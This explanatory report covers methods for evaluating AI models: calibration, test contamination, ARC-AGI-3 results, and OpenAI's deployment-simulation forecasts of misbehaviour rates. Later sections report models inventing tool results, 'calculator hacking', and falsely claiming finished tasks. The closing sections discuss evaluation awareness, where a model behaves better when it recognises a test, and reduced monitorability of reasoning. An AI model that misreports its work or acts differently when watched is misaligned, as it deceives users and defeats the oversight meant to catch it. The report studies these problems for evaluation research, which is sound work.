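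Yu and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation. They tested five methods that don't depend on the mix of labels on single categories of another dataset, where there was no misleading cue. The average correlation for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79. For these methods, the misleading cues therefore seem to be the main cause.

A lender with only one model needs more than a good rank correlation, because a method could rank 30 models correctly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 10 points. The lender can check for this by hiding the labels of a withheld region, estimating the accuracy there, and comparing the estimate with the actual accuracy.

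### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers can get a confidence score for its answer in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability of the answer's tokens | Different wordings of one answer share its probability |
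| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | The percentage is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question many times and count the most common answer | A consistent mistake looks like certainty |

Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For a longer answer, the probability of the text is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

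P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "It is Paris" 40%. Its probability for the answer is at least 90%, but the probability of either text understates this. Measuring agreement across samples avoids the problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. If 14 of 20 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. This takes 20 times the computing of a single answer, and it can't reveal a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Another option is to replace the model's own confidence with the estimate of a separate assessor, like the ones that predicted success from ratings of each question's demands.

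Developers can check all of these with ECE, but the result depends heavily on which questions they use. A model whose confidence is always 90% would have an ECE of 0% on an easy set where it gets 90% right, and 80% on a hard set where it gets 10% right.

Choosing hard questions by what a model got wrong can also make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If test makers keep only the 30 it got wrong, the same well-calibrated model now has 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. A newer model that shares some of its mistakes will also look overconfident, but less so. A high ECE on such a test therefore doesn't show how far to trust the model on ordinary work.

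*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small language model from 2024, on easy school science questions, then tested its calibration on harder science questions and on common-sense questions. The researchers report that their training method kept the model's confidence well calibrated on these new questions. All the questions were multiple-choice with short answers, so the result is weak evidence about a current model's confidence on expert problems or long tasks.

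In a long task, an agent might edit files and run programs over dozens of steps. If it has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 98% per step, it is about 36%, so a one-point error in the confidence for each step greatly changes the forecast for the whole task. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent can notice a failed test and repair its mistake, or build the next 30 steps on a wrong assumption.

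It is therefore safer to ask for one probability that the whole task will succeed and compare it with the outcomes. A company needs this probability before the task to decide whether to delegate it, and again afterwards to decide whether a person should check the work. One estimate can be better calibrated than the other, so the company has to test both. Long tasks take a lot of time to run and grade, which keeps samples small. If an agent gives 40 tasks an 80% chance of success, the observed success rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a perfectly calibrated agent could succeed on only 70% of them.

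## Test questions that a language model has not seen

Any check of a language model's accuracy or confidence is misleading if the model was trained on the answers. The lender can rule this out because it decides which loans go into training. A company that pays to use a language model can't rule it out, because the developer trained the model on text from much of the internet and seldom publishes a full list of that text. Some of it may contain test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. However, the company usually knows roughly when the developer stopped collecting the text.

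### The training cutoff as a decision date

Like the lender's decision date, the training cutoff separates what the model could have learned from what came later. A question first published after the cutoff can't be in the training text, so a set of such questions is an out-of-time test. The tester only needs to sort the questions by date and doesn't have to retrain the model.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applied this idea to programming problems and keeps adding new ones. A researcher can compare a model's score on problems from before its cutoff with its score on later ones, and a sharp drop suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier problems or their solutions. The evaluations found contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older, fixed set of programming problems.

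Other tests are updated in the same way. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes LiveBench, whose organisers add questions every week from sources such as recent news and research papers, and keep the newest ones unpublished. This takes constant work, and many fields have no steady supply of new questions. Scores from different months are also hard to compare because they come from different questions.

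For the same reason, a drop after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination. The later problems may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help separate the two explanations, as in this hypothetical example.

| Model | Score on 2024 problems | Score on 2025 problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff at the end of 2024 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| B, cutoff at the end of 2025 | 72% | 66% | −6 |

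Model B could have seen problems from both years, so its 6-point fall suggests that the 2025 problems were harder. Model A fell by 14 points more than Model B. With 400 problems from each year, the 95% margin on that difference is about 9 points if the four scores are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 14 points could reflect useful knowledge from 2025, such as changes to a programming language, as well as memorised solutions. They could also understate the effect of contamination, because the 2025 problems had less time to spread online before B's cutoff and B may have memorised fewer of them.

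The absence of a drop can also mislead. If someone publishes a textbook problem in 2025 with new names and numbers, the method for solving it is still the one in the textbook. A model that has memorised the textbook will then do equally well on questions from before and after its cutoff.

### Cutoffs that leak

The test also depends on knowing the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers state a cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only the main body of training text. Developers then fine-tune the model on newer material, such as users' ratings of its answers, which can reveal later events. The standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation can also reveal them. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly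 mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A model's own account of its cutoff isn't reliable either. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This result isn't conclusive, because the model could have guessed the date from newspaper reports published in October about a possible visit.

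The release date is a safer limit, since most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. A tester could also leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, much as the lender skips the loans issued in 2023. Both choices leave fewer questions for testing a model when it is new, which is when a company most needs the result.

A model with web search can look up answers from after its training cutoff. Testers therefore restrict the search to pages from before a chosen date, but this often fails. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they got a page supposedly published that January which highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. Later information gets in because website owners update old pages without changing the date and add sidebars with current news.

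The order of search results can leak later information even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. This probably happened because today's search engine ranks old pages by what people now find important. Testers can avoid this by searching a saved collection of dated pages with a simple word-matching method, though the results may be much worse.

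*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two types of leakage. Feature leakage comes from inputs that weren't available on the decision date, such as the revised unemployment rate in the lender's file. Parametric leakage comes from information already stored in the model's weights, so cleaning the test data can't remove it.

### Questions about the future

A question about an event that hasn't happened yet is the cleanest out-of-time test, because no one knows the answer yet. The tester records the model's forecast, waits for the outcome, and scores the forecast. This can take months or years, so researchers often backtest instead. They ask about past events and try to restrict the model to information from before those events.

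The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 only the answer "no" could have been confirmed. A model can therefore use the date of the test to answer correctly without forecasting. The lender would introduce a similar bias if it added only the early defaults from 2023 to its training data.

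Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, anyone who knew when the questions had resolved could easily answer at least 10% of them. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by now, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

Researchers also write questions from old news reports, which creates a different bias because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. The dataset includes altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues still found that weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

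A model may also match human forecasters by copying their forecasts, which weakens the comparison. Many questions come from prediction websites, where people may have posted probabilities and reasons for years. The model may have read those pages or be able to find them by searching.

Forecasting questions also tend to depend on the same few events, which can reward gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that is a toss-up. A forecaster who gives every answer 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who picks a winner and answers everything with certainty scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, for an average of 0.5. Gambling is much worse on average, but it beats the 50% forecast half the time. If several developers gamble on different candidates, one of them will probably top the ranking. The 20 questions provide only one independent observation, so a good test needs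 questions about many unrelated events.

### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about cutoffs by using models whose training text ends at a known date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies the use of language models to interpret central-bank statements for economic forecasters. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can predict the rise in inflation that followed a 2021 Federal Reserve statement without inferring it from the statement, because its training text describes the rise.

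One check is to give the model only a date and ask about an outcome that appears only in text written after that date. A correct answer suggests memory, since the model had no statement to read. But random guessing is an unfair baseline. A model trained on no text about 2022 could still predict that prices will rise, since they usually do, and would often be right. It is better to compare related models with different training cutoffs and check whether each does better on outcomes that its training text could have contained than on later ones.

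Even when the cutoffs are known, there may be too little data. If inflation rose in every quarter of a year, a model that remembers only that inflation rose that year will get all four quarters right. *Reading or Remembering?* finds too few years with mixed outcomes to tell whether a model remembers individual quarters.

The same design, with a much earlier cutoff, could test whether a model can make a discovery. A researcher could train a model on text published up to 1904 and ask it to solve the problem that led Einstein to special relativity in 1905. The result would be hard to interpret. Archives contain misdated documents and old books with modern introductions, which can leak the answer. The question is also a hint, because the researcher chose it knowing that it led to a discovery. Physicists had already published much of the mathematics by 1904, so the remaining step might be smaller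 than it seems. If the model failed, the reason might only be that it was weak, since there is far less text from before 1905 to train on. If it succeeded, a single discovery would be limited evidence that it could make others.

### Recent, secret and new questions

A question can be unseen in several ways, and each protects against a different problem.

| Property of the question | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
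|---|---|---|
| Recent | Memorising the answer from older text | The question restates an old one |
| Secret | Training on the question itself | The developer trains on many similar questions |
| New in structure | Relying on a method learned for that type of question | Similarity is hard to measure, and publication ends the novelty |

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Sculley and colleagues propose that testers treat a question as leaked as soon as anyone publishes it or sends it to a model over a network.

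Moving to secret questions can change a ranking sharply. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its widely used index of model capabilities to include a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Leakage of the old questions into training data could explain this, but the new tasks were also of a different type, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much was due to secrecy.

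The first two ARC-AGI tests show how a developer can prepare for questions that stay secret. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation scores models on private tasks. In May 2025 the best score listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) was 3.0%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

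The foundation believes that overfitting contributed to such gains. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The private tasks would then differ from the training tasks only in their details. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a task. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the instructions hadn't mentioned it. This strongly suggests that the model had learned from ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

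Results from a very small model are further evidence that familiarity with a test's format can raise scores substantially. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training the model and generating its answers took about four hours in total. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

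### Novelty for the system and its developer

Whether a task is new depends on the developer's experience as well as the system's. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued this in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A developer can give a system almost any skill by programming it in or supplying enough training data, so the skill alone shows little about the system's ability to learn. A chess program regularly meets positions it has never seen, but its developer knew it would be playing chess. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the task to be new to both the system and its developer.

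Sculley and colleagues similarly argue that a random split isn't enough for generative AI, and that tests should exclude any question too similar to something the model has seen. This is hard to do in practice because "too similar" has no agreed definition, and outsiders can't compare a question with training text that they can't read.

They also argue that a fixed public test can't stay free of leaks, so researchers should give up some reproducibility and use a steady supply of new tasks, which they propose to get from AI competitions. Many teams attempt a new task at the same time, so no team benefits from answers that became public after an earlier round. Organisers can also run the submitted models on an isolated computer to keep the test data secret.

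Some competitions score entries against answers that don't exist when the entries are submitted. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. For the Konwinski Prize, organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems that people report during that time. Other competitions commission new questions. An international team of mathematicians wrote those for the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

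Competitions can also leak answers. In one that asked teams to find artificial alien signals in radio data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the answers. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competing teams find such faults quickly. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, the Google-owned company that runs these competitions, so they have an interest in the proposal.

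The proposal is a strong way to prevent memorised answers, but most of these examples do not meet Chollet's standard. The teams in CAFA 5 knew they would be predicting protein functions and could build a system for that purpose. The isolated computer also works only for models that teams can upload, which excludes the many leading commercial models that run only on their developers' servers.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

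ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to test models on tasks that neither they nor their developers have prepared for. It consists of 135 small games, or environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though not every game uses all these controls. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the rules or the goal are.

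Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and in later ones the player must combine what they have learned. The games use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers treat two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

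The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over a network and keeps another 55 fully private for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and were designed to have different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely on their first try. Humans can solve 100% of the games partly because the foundation chose them this way, and any one person may have failed some of them. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

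The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level, the score is

S = (human actions/AI actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An AI that finished three levels out of five with twice the human number of actions would score 0.25 on each. Its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10%, even though it had finished more than half the levels. A low score can therefore hide a good deal of success. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

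In the April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get about that score by finishing only the first level in each of four five-level games at human speed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the original March scores with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The two models changed places when the revision used a more lenient human standard, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better.

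### From 0.50% to 99.9%

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember or do between moves. Before the release, a team at Duke University built a harness using three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a specially built harness mainly reflect its designers' work, and decided to leave such harnesses out of its official ranking.

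Scores in the official setup rose within six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%. The table compares the official setup, now called the Standard harness, with harnesses that use the developer's own features for managing the model's memory.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
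|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at release | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) first argued for these features with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet agreed the features are fair if the developer didn't design them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all customers.

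The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's features (the Provider Adapter harness), Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning-effort settings. In the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did 34 points better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Much of its difficulty in the Standard harness therefore seems to come from losing track of earlier work, although the foundation believes a truly general system should cope without OpenAI's features.

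Measuring progress requires comparing scores from the same column. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, or 99.9% and 38.3%. The second pair is less certain because OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 Sol test itself.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But it was much more expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

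### What success on unseen games supports

The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a new game of this type, since a score that high requires finishing practically every level. If Astra finished all 55 games, the earlier formula for withheld regions gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/55), or about 5%, on its chance of failing to finish another game drawn in the same way. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* described efficient adaptation leading to major innovations as well beyond current machines. Astra has since shown the efficient adaptation, but solving these games doesn't show that it can produce such innovations.

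The bound applies to new games in the same format. All 55 games use the same grid and the same few controls, so for a claim about new formats they count as one group. One success out of one gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is almost uninformative. Similarly, researchers who predicted language models' success on withheld tasks did worse when they withheld whole benchmarks.

How new the games were to the developers is also disputed. The format has been public since the foundation released a preview in 2025, so developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games without access to the private ones. Under the strict rule of Sculley and colleagues, the semi-private games themselves counted as leaked once the foundation had sent them to the first commercial model.

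The best evidence on this question concerns Opus 5. The foundation attributed the model's lead in July to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on similar games, though they can't show what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning and targeted training could both have contributed.

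Even if OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, each private game could have been new to the model, and the result would show that Astra can handle unseen cases of a familiar type. But the result would not meet Chollet's standard, because OpenAI would have prepared the model for the task. The public results don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games.

The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is as generally capable as a person. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A company that asks a model to negotiate with a supplier can't count on any of these conditions.

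## Predicting a new AI model's behaviour before release

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how often it will invent a search result or encourage a user's delusions in ordinary conversation. They can't infer these rates from its success at unseen games. They usually test it on prompts that are difficult or that made earlier models fail, but failure rates on such prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use, where most requests are harmless.

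In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts the rates by replaying old conversations through the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

### Replaying old conversations

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. It cuts each one off after a user's message and deletes the rest.
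2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer doesn't yet track.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the measurement, which here means fixing the instructions for a second language model that grades the replies. The share of replies in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

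Predicting a new AI model's behaviour before release combines the three tools from earlier sections. The developer forecasts later behaviour from earlier data, measures each category of behaviour separately, and checks whether the predicted rates match the observed ones.

Replacing the model is a deliberate concept shift, since the same conversation x can now get a different reply y. Unlike the lender, the developer can see this change at once by running the new model. But the developer still doesn't know what conversations the new model will receive, because people may use a better model for different things.

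The method also covers only one reply per conversation. If the new model replies differently, the user might too, and nobody knows what they would write. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The results therefore apply to this part of OpenAI's traffic.

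The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content or conversations, such as harassment and help with violent crime, and nine mostly covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for two earlier releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before release.

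After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the new forecasts used in the main analysis. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the team made these forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

The most cited result covers behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether these behaviours would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test, which uses challenging prompts.

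These percentages mean 12 and 7 correct out of 13. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4, although the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the percentages to the GPT-5.4 study. For GPT-5.4, the simulation got all four cases right and the challenging prompts got two right.

The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But three of the five cases concern the same category, extremism. The challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the challenging prompts got seven. Across all 20 categories, including those that the challenging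 prompts don't cover, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

Williams and colleagues compare the forecast and real rates using a multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

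Forecasts and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would also correlate highly, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

### Comparing the forecasts with no change

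Williams and colleagues' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast available, which is to copy the old rates. They scored each forecast by its average log loss, which developers also use to fit temperature scaling. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the results don't support the hypothesis.

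| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, invented tool results became three times as common, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. It also forecast a large fall in fabricated facts, but they became more common. Log loss gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few rows like these largely determine the average.

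Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in each of those categories. The simulation had the smaller error in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less, and nobody knows before release which categories will change more.

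The simulation had a lower average loss than forecasts based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory, because it had to correct an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Those forecasts were also rather easy to beat, because the team fitted a line with two parameters to only three earlier models for each category. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

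### The worst miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Based on the forecast, the developer would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

An error like this can come from a change in what users ask or from a difference between the simulation and the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on real GPT-5.4 conversations. These contain the messages users actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates comes from the simulation. They also compared this run with the original run on GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of the different messages.

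The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and has since changed it. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its software but can't control what users ask. But it doesn't show that the repaired method would have caught the increase, because the team discovered the fault only after the original method missed it.

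Only one case shows that the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team showed afterwards that an audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. The team knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in this period.

### Tools and the state of the world

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

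Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original task record, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated record and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

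This shows that one judge, based on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the records apart, but a more capable model might. The team also adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to make the records harder for this kind of judge to tell apart, so a judge not used in the tuning would be a stronger test.

### Who has checked the method

OpenAI developed the method, tested it, and holds the private conversations that the test requires. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined whether outsiders could use the method by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. WildChat data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared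 with 50% for guessing.

WildChat worked much less well for agents. In the six categories most relevant to agentic work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where these failures could occur.

Sheahan and Carroll also work at OpenAI, so this isn't an outside replication. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) isn't one either. It describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use them. The bank uses simulation to catch faults and relies on live trials to decide on release. It replaces any tool that could change a customer's account with a stand-in, so the simulation doesn't test the effects of those changes. An outside replication would need another developer to register forecasts from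 its own traffic and publish the outcomes.

OpenAI now uses the method for releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will violate the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. To look for changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations would tend to cancel. It found two statistically significant changes: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. But it used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. At that level, testing ten categories with no real changes would produce one false positive on average.

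According to the same document, OpenAI couldn't fairly complete the last step, checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, because it had changed its simulation so much since the previous release. Improving the method makes this check harder, but a developer could keep the old version running until it has scored the old forecasts.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It breaks the assumption that test cases resemble cases in use, and it does so in a way that depends on the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, the measured rate will be

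0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%.

If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. Neither a larger test nor reweighting would help much, because the test contains almost no conversations that the model takes to be real.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether the conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for metagaming (any reasoning about how people oversee or score it).

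| Conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer or user, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. In each of the traditional tests, the model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of cases as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

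The first column probably overstates the problem, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. A model can also notice a test without writing that down, so the mentions of alignment tests may understate the problem. OpenAI reports in a post on metagaming that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

The match between real and simulated traffic is strong evidence for GPT-5.2, but the test conditions were favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might notice that it didn't write them. One commenter on the forum version suggests that failing tools and unexpected file changes make models suspicious and are more common in real use, which may explain the slightly lower rates in simulation.

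A related weakness is that the graders rely on the model's reasoning to judge, for example, whether it knew that a claim was false. This stops working if models reason less openly. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts of dishonest behaviour could therefore become less reliable even if the simulated conversations are perfect.

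### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

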